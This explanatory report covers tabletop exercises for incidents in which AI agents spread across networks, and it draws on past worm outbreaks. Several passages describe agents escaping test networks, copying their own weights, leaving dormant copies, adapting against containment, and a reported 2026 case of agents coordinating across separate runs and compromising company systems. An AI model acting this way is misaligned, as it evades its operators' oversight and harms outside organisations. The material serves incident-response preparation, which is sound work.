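# Tabletop exercises for incidents in which AI agents spread across networks

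## What kind of incident is rehearsed, and what is a tabletop exercise?

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one, without touching any live system. Hospitals, banks, power companies and governments hold these exercises for floods, fires and computer break-ins. A newer subject is an AI agent (software built on an AI model) that moves from computer to computer without authorisation. In this kind of incident, the people responsible for the agent try to find out where it is, stop it and warn anyone it may have reached.

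Exercises on this subject use terms from computer security and AI safety that are not always compatible. "Spreading", "incident" and "control" each have more than one meaning, and what the players should do depends on which meaning is used.

### Hosts, worms and agents

A host is a computer on a network, either a physical machine or a virtual one (a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others). A network is a set of hosts that can exchange data, and the internet connects many networks.

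A worm is a program that copies itself from host to host without a person's help. Its author writes its instructions before release, including which weakness to look for, what to do on arrival, and how to pick the next host. The author can include branches or send new instructions later, but an ordinary worm cannot come up with a technique that nobody put into it. This helps responders, because an analyst who has taken one copy apart knows roughly what the others will do, and administrators can stop the worm on any host by patching the weakness.

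*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent consists of a model, the trained program that takes in text or other data and produces an output, and scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects the model to tools. The scaffolding gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model then outputs an action to take, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffolding carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats. One system may also contain several sub-agents, with further software to pass messages between them.

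Nobody writes an agent's next step in advance, so if one route is closed the agent may try another, and two agents with the same goal may behave differently on similar hosts. In October 2026 three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, published a voluntary guide for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents. The guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), attributes the new difficulties to agents' "nondeterministic nature and capacity for autonomous action", and advises organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. Closing one weakness therefore gives less assurance against an agent than against a worm. The two categories can overlap, since a self-copying program might also consult a model about what to do next.

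### What "spreading" can mean

A news report that an agent "spread" to another company could describe any of three situations, and a responder has different options in each.

The agent may act on further hosts while its model stays on the provider's computers, so that only commands and their effects reach the new hosts. In that case, the provider can refuse further requests from the agent, and the scaffolding will receive no more decisions, wherever it is running. The provider may also have a record of all the model's inputs and outputs. Responders still have to clean up, because altered files, stolen passwords and programs the agent left running remain after the model is cut off.

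Alternatively, copies of the model itself may run elsewhere. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. The original provider cannot switch off such a copy. Responders have to find every host that runs one, and those hosts may belong to strangers in other countries who keep no useful records. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to create or maintain copies among the capabilities relevant to losing control, and note that a system with this ability could be difficult to contain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or restart itself once responders relax their restrictions. Inactivity would then be poor evidence that the incident is over. Responders face much the same problem from the start if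 the agent is built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, because no single provider can switch the model off.

The remaining possibility is that agents from separate tasks begin to work together. They share information or a common plan, and none of them has to move to a new machine. The operator, the organisation that runs the agents and sets their tasks, may have started every one of them properly. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes an incident between May and July 2026 in which agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, communicated across runs meant to stay separate and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A responder who stops one agent in such a group leaves the others running, and they may already have whatever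 the first one found. It helps responders to know which other agents could read what the stopped agent wrote. Gruetzemacher thinks that unplanned coordination may be simple to end if responders can find and disable the mechanism that links the agents.

A single incident can combine all of this. But if a scenario tells players only that "the agent has spread", they may misunderstand one another. Players who picture a model hosted by the provider will call the provider and consider the worst over, while others will assume copies are spread across the network and start searching hosts. The scenario's writer has to know which situation it describes, even if the players must discover it.

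### Control incidents and near-misses

In their October 2026 guide, NIST, NSA and CISA call the general event an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write for AI under an executive order of 29 September 2026. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". The guide uses "SI agent" to mean an AI agent of the kind described above, not a hypothetical system more intelligent than humans.

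The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must define the intended task or secure human oversight, but they can be implicit, so the operator need not have specifically forbidden what the agent did. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if no outside party suffers. The agencies do not settle what counts as "significant" and leave common severity scores to future work.

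"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. A footnote applies this to hijacked agents. An attacker might plant text on a web page for an agent to read and treat as an order (a prompt injection), or somebody might deliberately train a model to misbehave at a hidden signal (a backdoor). The agencies regard the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

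This distinction is clear but hard to apply. Two incidents could involve the same agent, the same hosts and the same damage, yet only one would be a control incident, because the distinction depends on where the order came from. Responders may not know that in the first hours. An exercise designer can use the definition to decide what happened in the scenario, but it would be unwise to make players classify the incident before they act.

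A near-miss is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an operator might discover that a supposedly closed test network had an open route to the internet that no agent had used yet.

Neither term replaces the older "cybersecurity incident". In a control incident the AI system causes the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. A control incident can cause a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA also count some actions outside the cyber domain as possible control incidents, such as an agent making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders or moving machinery. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May 2026, had already separated AI as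 the object of an attack from AI as the subject that causes harm. The second category was wider than the October term because it included people who misuse a working model for crime.

Companies had asked for a change of this kind. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The established definition begins with events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", but an agent may be using access that its operator gave it. The definition also covers violations of security policy, however, so it seems to fit these cases poorly rather than exclude them.

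### Loss of control

A control incident is far less serious than a loss of control. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". By that definition, an agent that breaks out of a test network and runs for an afternoon before its operator shuts it down has caused a control incident but not a loss of control.

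The terms "control incident" and "loss of control" overlap, but neither contains the other. A loss of control need not begin as a control incident. Bengio and colleagues allow that a person might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control. If the system then escaped everyone's control, including that person's, the result would be a loss of control, but the October definition would not cover its beginning because it began with an instruction.

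*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition of loss of control, which includes cases in which people passively cede control. The Safety Report treats those cases separately. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly still, to cover any case in which people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This definition does not require recovery to be ruinously expensive, so a shorter and more local failure might qualify.

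Gruetzemacher notes that there is no generally agreed definition and adopts the Safety Report's because he wants to plan only for catastrophes. He then divides the recoverable cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. He recommends planned, escalating measures for this because such a system will adapt to each one. In accidental loss of control, the trouble comes from how systems interact, for example when agents compete for resources faster than people can intervene. For this he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the process should stop once the links that sustain it are cut. He concedes that some cases will combine the two.

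How an incident is defined determines who should take part in the exercise. An exercise on a control incident may need a company's security staff, its managers and its model provider. Gruetzemacher's severe cases involve shutting down national networks or power supplies, so an exercise on them makes little sense without governments.

### Tabletop exercises and their relatives

The standard American vocabulary for exercises comes from *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, which Grance, Nolan and colleagues wrote for NIST in 2006. It describes an exercise as a simulation of an emergency that checks whether some part of a plan would work. In a tabletop exercise, the people with duties under the plan meet in a classroom or in small groups. A facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions about it. The participants discuss their roles, how they would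 coordinate and what they would decide, without deploying any equipment.

In a functional exercise, people perform their duties in a simulated environment instead of describing them. Grance and colleagues use "test" to mean a measured check of whether a system or component works, in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. If a company wanted to be able to cut an agent off from its model, its staff would use a tabletop exercise to discuss who may give the order and whom that person would call. In a functional exercise, they would send the messages and cut off the agent on a replica of the system. A test would measure how many seconds the cut-off takes.

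A wargame is an exercise in which the players' choices, often including those of an opponent, change what happens next. The nearest category in the teaching material of FEMA, the US disaster-management agency, is the "game". In FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the consequences of players' actions in a game may be scripted beforehand or decided during play. A plain tabletop exercise can follow its script whatever the players choose. The border between the two is not sharp, and Grance and colleagues acknowledge that organisations use the terms differently. The distinction still matters somewhat for AI agents. A fixed script suits a worm, because its author also fixed its behaviour in advance, but an agent that tries another route when responders block the first is more like an opponent.

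An inject is a new piece of information that the organisers give players during the exercise to force a decision. Grance and colleagues call it a message inject and define it as a message scripted in advance. It might be a note that a hosting company has found unexplained activity on a customer's machine and wants to know within the hour whether to disconnect it. Immediately after the exercise, staff and participants hold a debrief, which practitioners call a hotwash. The organisers' findings and recommendations then go into an after-action report. FEMA pairs this report with an improvement plan, so that it records strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. Responders also write after-action reports on real incidents.

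Grance and colleagues wrote their 2006 guide for exercises within a single organisation and expressly excluded large events that involve several. An incident in which an agent has reached another company's hosts is therefore outside the guide's scope.

### The stages of incident response

Exercises usually follow the order in which responders would work. NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, organizations limit what agents can reach, build ways to stop them and train staff. To detect incidents, they look for unexpected activity and make sure the monitors themselves are sound. When they respond, they preserve evidence and shut the activity down. During recovery, they return agents to use after checking that the barriers around them now hold. They report the incident to affected parties, the government and the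 public.

In the programme of a May workshop, NIST (2026) set out an older scheme with four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops an incident from reaching further systems, and eradication removes its cause. The order matters with agents because, as Gruetzemacher argues, lifting containment before the threat is gone puts everyone back where they were before containment began. He also adds a verification stage after detection to establish that the alarm is real. The newer five-stage scheme lists reporting separately, which suits incidents that cross from one organisation into another. Reporting cannot wait until the end, however, because the agencies ask organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident, and a company whose machines an agent has entered needs to hear early.

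Exercises are part of preparation. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to run drills and simulations of control incidents that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting as well as the shutdown.

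## How are cyber exercises run, and do they improve the real response?

The agencies recommend drills on the assumption that they help. There is plenty of public guidance on how to build an exercise, but much less evidence that exercises improve how people respond in a real emergency.

The main US doctrine is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), which covers every kind of emergency. It describes a cycle in which organisers design an exercise, hold it, evaluate it and use the results to plan the next one. Grance and colleagues follow much the same order in their guide for computer systems. CISA offers free kits based on the doctrine, which organisations can fill in with their own details, and CISA (2023) reports more than 100 sample manuals in its library.

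### Objectives, then a scenario

FEMA's doctrine puts objectives before the scenario. Senior leaders set priorities, and planners turn these into a few actions they want to see participants take, then write a scenario that requires those actions. Organisers who start with an exciting story might discover during the exercise that nobody had to make the decision they cared about.

An exercise objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. FEMA gives the example of a fictional city whose staff must receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it, following the city's emergency plan. An observer can time the staff doing this, but players in a tabletop exercise could only explain who would write the alert and who would have to approve it.

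Tabletop objectives are often looser. In its public kit for exercises on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), CISA (2023) suggests examining an organisation's ability "to respond to a significant cyber incident". This objective seems too broad for anyone to fail. CISA expects organisers to edit the kit, and they should probably start with this line. A more specific objective, such as "Establish who can approve a ransom payment, and whether that person's deputy knows it", would give evaluators something to look for.

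The planners then write a scenario. FEMA wants it to be plausible, realistic and challenging, and to let players show whether they meet the objectives. For each objective, the planners name the capability they want to assess and the critical tasks that make it up, so the evaluators know beforehand what to look for.

### Planners, players and the facilitator

In its handbook for exercise planners, CISA (2023) assumes at least three months of preparation. The planning team agrees on the concept and objectives at the start, and settles the scenario and format about two weeks later. Six to eight weeks before the exercise, it reviews the draft manual and chooses the staff, and the invitations go out soon afterwards. At a final meeting, the team checks that everything is ready, and FEMA wants no major changes to the design from then on.

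The planning team should include people from the departments that would respond, and perhaps police, regulators or important suppliers. Planners should not be players, because they know the script. FEMA lets organisations with few staff use the same people in both roles, provided they don't reveal the script to other players.

CISA wants players who have the authority to speak for their organisation or department. A security analyst may say that the company would disconnect a customer's machine, but this reveals little if only the chief executive could make that decision. Rehearsing without the chief executive might still be worthwhile, since an incident may well start at night or during a holiday, but the planners should do so deliberately.

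One facilitator can run a single discussion with up to about 25 or 30 players. Larger exercises split into tables by department or organisation, ideally with a facilitator and an evaluator at each. The standard agenda allows four hours. The handbook strongly recommends refreshments because people engage more with the material when they aren't hungry.

The facilitator decides who receives each message and draws in people who have said little. CISA also asks the facilitator to guide players "toward sound decisions". This makes sense if the purpose is to teach, but it may lead evaluators to overestimate how well the group would do in a real incident, when it would have no facilitator.

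### One inject, from the message to the notes

CISA's ransomware kit has two modules covering eleven fictional days. In the first module, the maker of the organisation's operating system has stopped issuing security fixes, a thief steals an employee's laptop, and CISA warns of a new kind of ransomware. A system administrator then follows a link in an email about retirement savings that appears to come from a colleague. The players discuss how they would respond to each event, and they also answer the kit's questions about staff training and how employees report suspicious messages.

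The second module begins with unexplained data leaving the network. Employees notice changes to the organisation's website. The central inject comes at 9 a.m. on Day 9, when computers throughout the organisation show a blank red screen and then a demand for payment in bitcoin, with a warning that the decryption key will expire in 48 hours. The next day, a security researcher reports that a known group is offering the organisation's personal records for sale. By Day 11, the story is spreading on social media and reporters are asking for comment.

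After the second module, the facilitator asks what the organisation's priorities are, how serious the incident is on its own severity scale, and whom it must notify. The facilitator also asks how the organisation would decide whether to pay, with sub-questions about existing policies, the insurer's role, the arguments for and against paying, and the legal and reputational consequences. The kit is meant to test whether the organisation has a way to make that decision within 48 hours, and it gives no correct answer.

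CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells evaluators to record each decision, who made it, what triggered it, how the players reached it and what resulted. If the players found a solution, the notes should also name the person responsible for it and the deadline for finishing it. Evaluators must not prompt the players or answer for them.

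Suppose the finance director says she would approve the ransom payment, and the head of IT replies that only the board can do so. The evaluator would record both positions, the 48-hour deadline that prompted the discussion, and that neither person referred to the response plan. If the group moved on without settling the matter, the evaluator would also note it as unresolved. The disagreement is probably the most useful thing the exercise could have produced, and discovering it on Day 9 of a real incident would have been far more damaging.

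Some answers cannot be checked through discussion. The head of IT may say that staff could restore every machine from backups within a day. An evaluator can note the claim and ask when anybody last tried, but only a test would show whether the backups work.

### From notes to an improvement plan

When play ends, the facilitator leads the hotwash, in which players say whether they met the objectives, what went well and which gaps remain. The evaluators collect feedback forms and question anyone whose reasoning they missed. They then hold a separate debrief with the facilitators, where each person names three strengths and three areas for improvement.

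To analyse an exercise, CISA has evaluators compare the discussion with the organisation's existing plans and explain any differences. This works well for finding people who do not know the plan, but it is less reliable when everybody follows a bad plan, because there are then no differences to explain. CISA partly deals with this by asking for the root causes of problems, which may lie in the plan itself.

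In the ransom example, "poor communication" would be a weak finding, because the root cause might be that the plan doesn't name anyone who can approve a payment. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) applies the same five tests to corrective actions as to objectives. "Improve decision-making" would fail them, but "the chief lawyer will add a named decision-maker and a deputy to the plan by 31 March" would pass.

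Evaluation forms can also produce a score. A template from Secure Community Network (2024), a security organisation for Jewish communities in North America, has spaces for each capability target, its critical tasks, the evaluator's observations and a rating. It averages the points into an overall rating, which can hide a decisive failure. An organisation that handles the press, its staff and its insurer well might score respectably even if nobody can disconnect the affected machines.

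The improvement plan gives each corrective action an owner and a deadline. CISA leaves the organisation's leaders responsible for carrying out these actions. Evaluators can recommend changes but usually cannot order or pay for them, and several well-run exercises have failed at this stage because the recommended changes were not made.

### The large recurring exercises

Governments and industries hold large exercises to test whether hundreds of organisations would work together, which a tabletop exercise for one company cannot show. Four of the best-known large exercises differ considerably in what participants have to do.

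| Exercise | Organiser and purpose | Size | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm | CISA; national coordination in a major cyber incident | More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations in 2024 | Functional exercise over three days, from players' own workplaces |
| GridEx | NERC, the North American electricity reliability body; cyber and physical attacks on the grid | More than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations in 2023 | Two days of play at many sites, with a separate tabletop for executives |
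| Locked Shields | NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia; technical defence under attack | More than 4,000 people from 41 nations in 2026 | Live-fire contest on replica systems |
| Quantum Dawn | SIFMA, a US securities industry association; keeping financial markets working | More than 900 people from over 240 institutions in 2021 | Simulated crisis focused on communication and decisions |

Cyber Storm has the most detailed public record. CISA has run it every two years or so since 2006, and Congress has authorised it as the National Cyber Exercise. In the April 2024 exercise, a fictional group attacked badly configured cloud services, with food and agriculture as the main target. *Cyber Storm IX* (CISA, 2024) lists participants from 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, 11 partner nations and more than 100 private organisations. Controllers in Arlington, Virginia, directed events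 while the players worked at their usual desks. CISA had prepared the players with three seminars and three tabletop exercises.

Some failures were mundane. Several organisations found that their main communication channel did not work during the incident and that they had no backup on record. Others did not know whom to contact, inside or outside the organisation. Most had never studied the contracts setting out what help their cloud providers owed them, and many were surprised by how little those providers could see inside a customer's systems.

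The cloud providers had staff standing by to help but received far fewer inquiries than they expected. CISA infers that affected organisations are slow to contact their providers. It also acknowledges that some players had not yet discovered the cloud incident when the exercise ended, and that others may have been able to cope alone. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would have needed to know when each team discovered the problem and whether it then considered contacting its provider.

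The government's part was incomplete. CISA and other agencies rated the invented incident "High", but the interagency group that coordinates policy said the incident's size should realistically make it "Severe". Some important agencies could not spare the staff to contribute to the rating. Time also ran out before players could see fully how the special coordination group that the government forms for significant incidents works. CISA points out that an agency too busy for an exercise may also be too busy to respond to an incident that begins during another crisis.

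CISA drew its findings from observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefs and meetings after the event. These are reasonable ways to find problems, but they cannot establish that participants responded better afterwards. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023) records that participants in March 2022 found the exercise realistic and useful. It is hard to compare their performance with that in other editions, because the attacks were different and many of the players changed.

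CISA planned a tenth edition of its Cyber Storm exercise for autumn 2026, with 2,000 owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement, published in HSToday as *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, presents testimonials as results. One state agency representative thought the exercise had improved the agency's posture tenfold, but the announcement does not define that improvement.

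GridEx also takes place every two years. Utilities adapt a common scenario to their own equipment, while senior executives and officials discuss decisions that no single utility could make. NERC publishes recommendations after each exercise but not scores for individual companies. Withholding scores may make utilities more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has fixed an earlier weakness.

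In Locked Shields, by contrast, the attacks are real, although the systems exist only for the exercise. National teams defend their networks against an attacking team and also handle legal questions and the press. Fixed Intel's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that the exercise has grown from four nations in its first edition to 41. The organisers score the teams and announce the leaders. These scores are better evidence of skill than a discussion because they are based on what people did. But they compare teams with one another on a particular set of systems, and a winning team may work for a government whose ministries would take days to agree on a shutdown.

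Quantum Dawn is closer to the decisions a chief executive would face. In 2021 SIFMA ran a ransomware scenario with banks, regulators and central banks in more than 20 countries, and in 2023 it rehearsed the failure of an important outside supplier. The public summaries focus on communication between institutions and recommend improvements, but they do not measure whether earlier recommendations worked.

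### Evidence that exercises help

The ideal study would give exercises to a random half of a set of similar organisations, then compare how they all handled a real emergency. Researchers can't arrange a real emergency, and emergencies differ so much that the results would be hard to interpret even if both groups happened to face one. Researchers therefore tend to measure participants' knowledge, confidence or performance in a further exercise.

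In 2004, Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues reviewed studies of training hospital staff for mass-casualty incidents. Of the 21 usable studies they found, 17 were about disaster drills. The drills helped staff learn procedures and exposed problems with command, communication and the movement of patients. But most of the studies had serious design weaknesses, and too few covered other methods, including tabletop exercises, to support a firm conclusion about those methods.

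Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) studied discussions more directly. They designed and ran 31 tabletop exercises with US state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006, then analysed participants' own assessments, evaluation forms and after-action reports. Nearly all the departments struggled with the same problems, including communications, command and the capacity to treat a surge of patients. This is decent evidence that tabletop exercises can find weaknesses, but the study had no comparison group and did not follow the departments into later emergencies. Dausey and colleagues called for reliable measures of performance and for repeat exercises to check whether changes had helped.

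Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises reported feeling better prepared. The study has the considerable advantage of covering a real event, but people who attend exercises may also have more experience of emergencies or more interest in them, and feeling prepared is only loosely connected with treating patients sooner.

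Companies that sell security services report much more impressive figures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022*, based on 550 organisations that had suffered breaches, put the average cost at $3.26 million for those with a response team and a tested plan, and at $5.92 million for those with neither. The $2.66 million difference can't be credited to exercises alone, because organisations that test their plans probably also have more security staff, better records and more attentive managers, any of which could reduce the cost. IBM also sells help with both response teams and plan testing, and its comparison does not separate their effects.

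The evidence that exercises reveal problems is fairly good, but the evidence that they improve the eventual response is weak, partly because few people have measured it well. This weak evidence does not show that exercises have no effect. Leaving a plan untested is not safe either. Britain's health service, for example, had not rehearsed its cyber plan locally before the WannaCry worm struck in 2017.

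### Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion

Two American exercises each simulated a kind of disaster that occurred soon afterward. Neither was a cyber exercise, but both were documented well enough to trace what happened to their findings in the real event.

In July 2004, FEMA and Louisiana brought about 300 officials together in Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving hurricane sent water over the levees and flooded New Orleans, and the planners expected more than 60,000 deaths. Participants spent about a week writing parts of a response plan, so the exercise was closer to a planning workshop than to a test of an existing plan. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed well over a thousand people, far fewer than the planners had expected from Pam.

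The US Senate's committee on homeland security examined the connection between the Hurricane Pam exercise and the response to Katrina in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006). Participants in Pam had recognised that many residents had no car and would need transport. A state plan adopted in 2005 made Louisiana's transport department responsible for arranging it, but the department had made no preparations when Katrina arrived. The plan for moving survivors out of the flooded city was also unfinished. FEMA had postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money, and some of the work resumed only weeks before the storm.

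The evacuation by car went much better, and more than a million people left the region. Louisiana had revised its traffic plan after severe jams during the evacuation for Hurricane Ivan in September 2004. The Pam exercise may have contributed to officials' sense of urgency, but no one can separate its effect from Ivan's using the public record.

The US health department ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 people in the United States. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states and many hospitals, local health departments and companies. *The New York Times* published the draft after-action report in March 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

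The players had been unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states had no consistent way to request supplies. According to the draft, the country also could not itself make enough protective equipment and other medical supplies, and the health department lacked the money and clear legal authority it would need. Many of the same problems returned within months. States competed for masks, and the federal government reorganized its leadership of the response mid-crisis.

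Louisiana's case is a better test of the value of exercises than the health department's. The department had only a few months between the last exercise and the pandemic, which was enough time to settle some questions of authority and procedure but not to build a domestic supply industry. Louisiana had just over a year, and arranging buses was within its power. In both cases, the exercise correctly identified important problems, but nobody had the money, authority and inclination to fix them before the disaster.

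### Objections and replies

One objection to exercises is that organisers can rehearse only what they think of. Crimson Contagion and much of Britain's planning concerned influenza, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. FEMA's method may add to the problem, because a scenario written around existing objectives tends to test capabilities the organisation already knows it needs.

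Wargame scholars often reply with a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling, that even a rigorous analyst cannot list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent can supply some of them, but only if the organisers let the opponent win, which they do not always do. In Millennium Challenge, a large US military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the opposing side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and later restricted what he could do. A tabletop exercise with a fixed script has no such opponent, so the reply does little to defend it.

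Players also know that the exercise isn't real. In CISA's ransomware kit, the overview at the front of the manual reveals that attackers will get in through a deceptive email and install ransomware, so an attentive player knows what is coming before Day 1. The planner handbook encourages players to take their time, whereas a real team might be exhausted and working from contradictory reports. Perla and McGrady argued in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that a good game overcomes some of this artificiality because players become absorbed in a story and experience the consequences of their own decisions. That seems to explain why people remember games, but they may not remember the right lesson, since a vivid but unrealistic scenario could be just as memorable.

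The lack of a measured outcome is a harder objection to answer. In *The Epistemology of War Games* (2006), Rubel defended a more modest use of games, to reveal relationships within a problem that people had not noticed. On this view, an exercise is useful if it shows that two departments are each waiting for the other to act, even if it proves nothing about the next incident. But such a finding would not justify a company's claim that the exercise had made it ready.

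Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how cyber weapons and vulnerabilities affected decisions about nuclear forces by running the same crisis game, with controlled variations, for 580 players. Repeating the game let them compare groups instead of building a theory on a single session. But they measured decisions only within the game, so their method cannot show that playing it would improve anyone's decisions in a real crisis.

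Repeating an exercise could be simpler for organisations that mainly want to respond better. They could set a timed task like those FEMA describes, correct the problems they find, and give the same task to a different shift some months later without telling that shift the scenario. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that agencies and infrastructure operators should share exercise criteria, because a completed assessment cannot show whether defences and procedures will work together. Common criteria would also let organisations use a second exercise to check the corrections from the first, a step that Hurricane Pam's organisers never completed.

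## What did past worm outbreaks teach responders?

Responders have dealt with large worm outbreaks since 1988, and for several outbreaks there are good records of who did what and when. These outbreaks are the nearest large-scale precedent for an agent spreading across networks. The precedent is a loose one because responders often stopped a worm by exploiting something fixed in its code. Other parts of the response depended little on the code and would probably matter just as much with an agent.

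### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. He apparently meant no damage, but a design mistake let the worm reinfect the same machine repeatedly until the machine could do nothing else. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected hosts was little more than a guess.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere took copies of the Morris worm apart through the night and had working fixes within about a day. Distributing the fixes was harder, because the programmers shared them by email and many administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous apology with advice on stopping the worm, but the overloaded network delayed the message until most sites no longer needed it.

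Within weeks of the 1988 Morris worm, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, with a telephone hotline. Other countries and many companies later copied the idea. Responders had learned that they need to know whom to call and how to reach them without using the affected network. This lesson applies however a worm works, and it may matter more with an AI agent, since an agent with access to its operator's email could read the responders' plans as well as disrupt their delivery.

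### Slammer and the time it takes to hold a meeting

A hotline helps only if the outbreak lasts long enough for somebody to call it. The Slammer, or Sapphire, worm began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight in New York. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. In announcing the results, Moore and colleagues said the worm had infected at least 75,000 hosts, and probably considerably more.

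These two figures give a rough time for the outbreak. Growing from one host to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each is 138 seconds. The real outbreak took somewhat longer because the worm's own traffic clogged the network. After about three minutes, the worm was scanning for new hosts more than 55 million times a second, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90% of vulnerable hosts.

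People convene far more slowly than Slammer spread. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, gives a timeline of the health service's response to a later worm, WannaCry. NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m., declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and decided at 6:45 p.m. that it would lead the response. The declaration alone took 174 minutes, about 75 times the calculated time Slammer took to spread. Even a team that assembled in 15 minutes, which few companies could manage after midnight on a Saturday, would have met after Slammer had reached nearly everything it could infect.

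Most worms have spread more slowly. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 hosts in July 2001, had a doubling time of 37 minutes. At that rate, a worm takes about ten hours to infect 75,000 hosts, and the number of infected hosts grows about 26-fold during a delay of 174 minutes. A response that starts after that delay can still prevent most of the damage.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues) concluded that the worm's speed made human response ineffective. That was true of the spread, but people still did the cleanup. Every copy sent the same kind of message to the same network port on other computers, so network operators could block the traffic with one rule. Restarting a machine removed the worm from its memory, and a patch Microsoft had published six months earlier prevented reinfection.

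Any measure meant to stop an outbreak in its first minutes must be approved in advance and already running. In a tabletop exercise, it is useful to ask players who authorised the automatic cut-off and who may reverse it, but not what they would do at minute three.

An agent would probably spread more slowly than the Slammer worm. Slammer was tiny, and its copies sent messages without waiting for replies. An agent has to wait for its model to choose each action, and copying the model itself means moving a very large file. Responders might therefore have hours to act. But they could not count on a single rule to block every copy, because an agent could keep changing the kind of traffic it uses.

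### Conficker and the race for domain names

Responders had months to deal with the Conficker worm. Microsoft issued an urgent patch for a Windows flaw on 23 October 2008, and the worm appeared about four weeks later, spreading among unpatched machines. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm. It reports that about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to enter one monitoring network for most of 20 November, and that the figure was 115,000 by nine the next morning.

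The worm turned infected computers into a botnet, a group of machines that one party can command remotely. To receive commands, each copy calculated a list of 250 domain names (internet addresses in words, such as example.com) every day and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. But researchers worked out the calculation from captured copies, so they also knew which names the worm would try on any future day. If they registered all of the names first, the infected machines would contact the researchers' computers, and the author could not use those names to send instructions.

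The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008. It held the domain names for about two weeks, then could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control.

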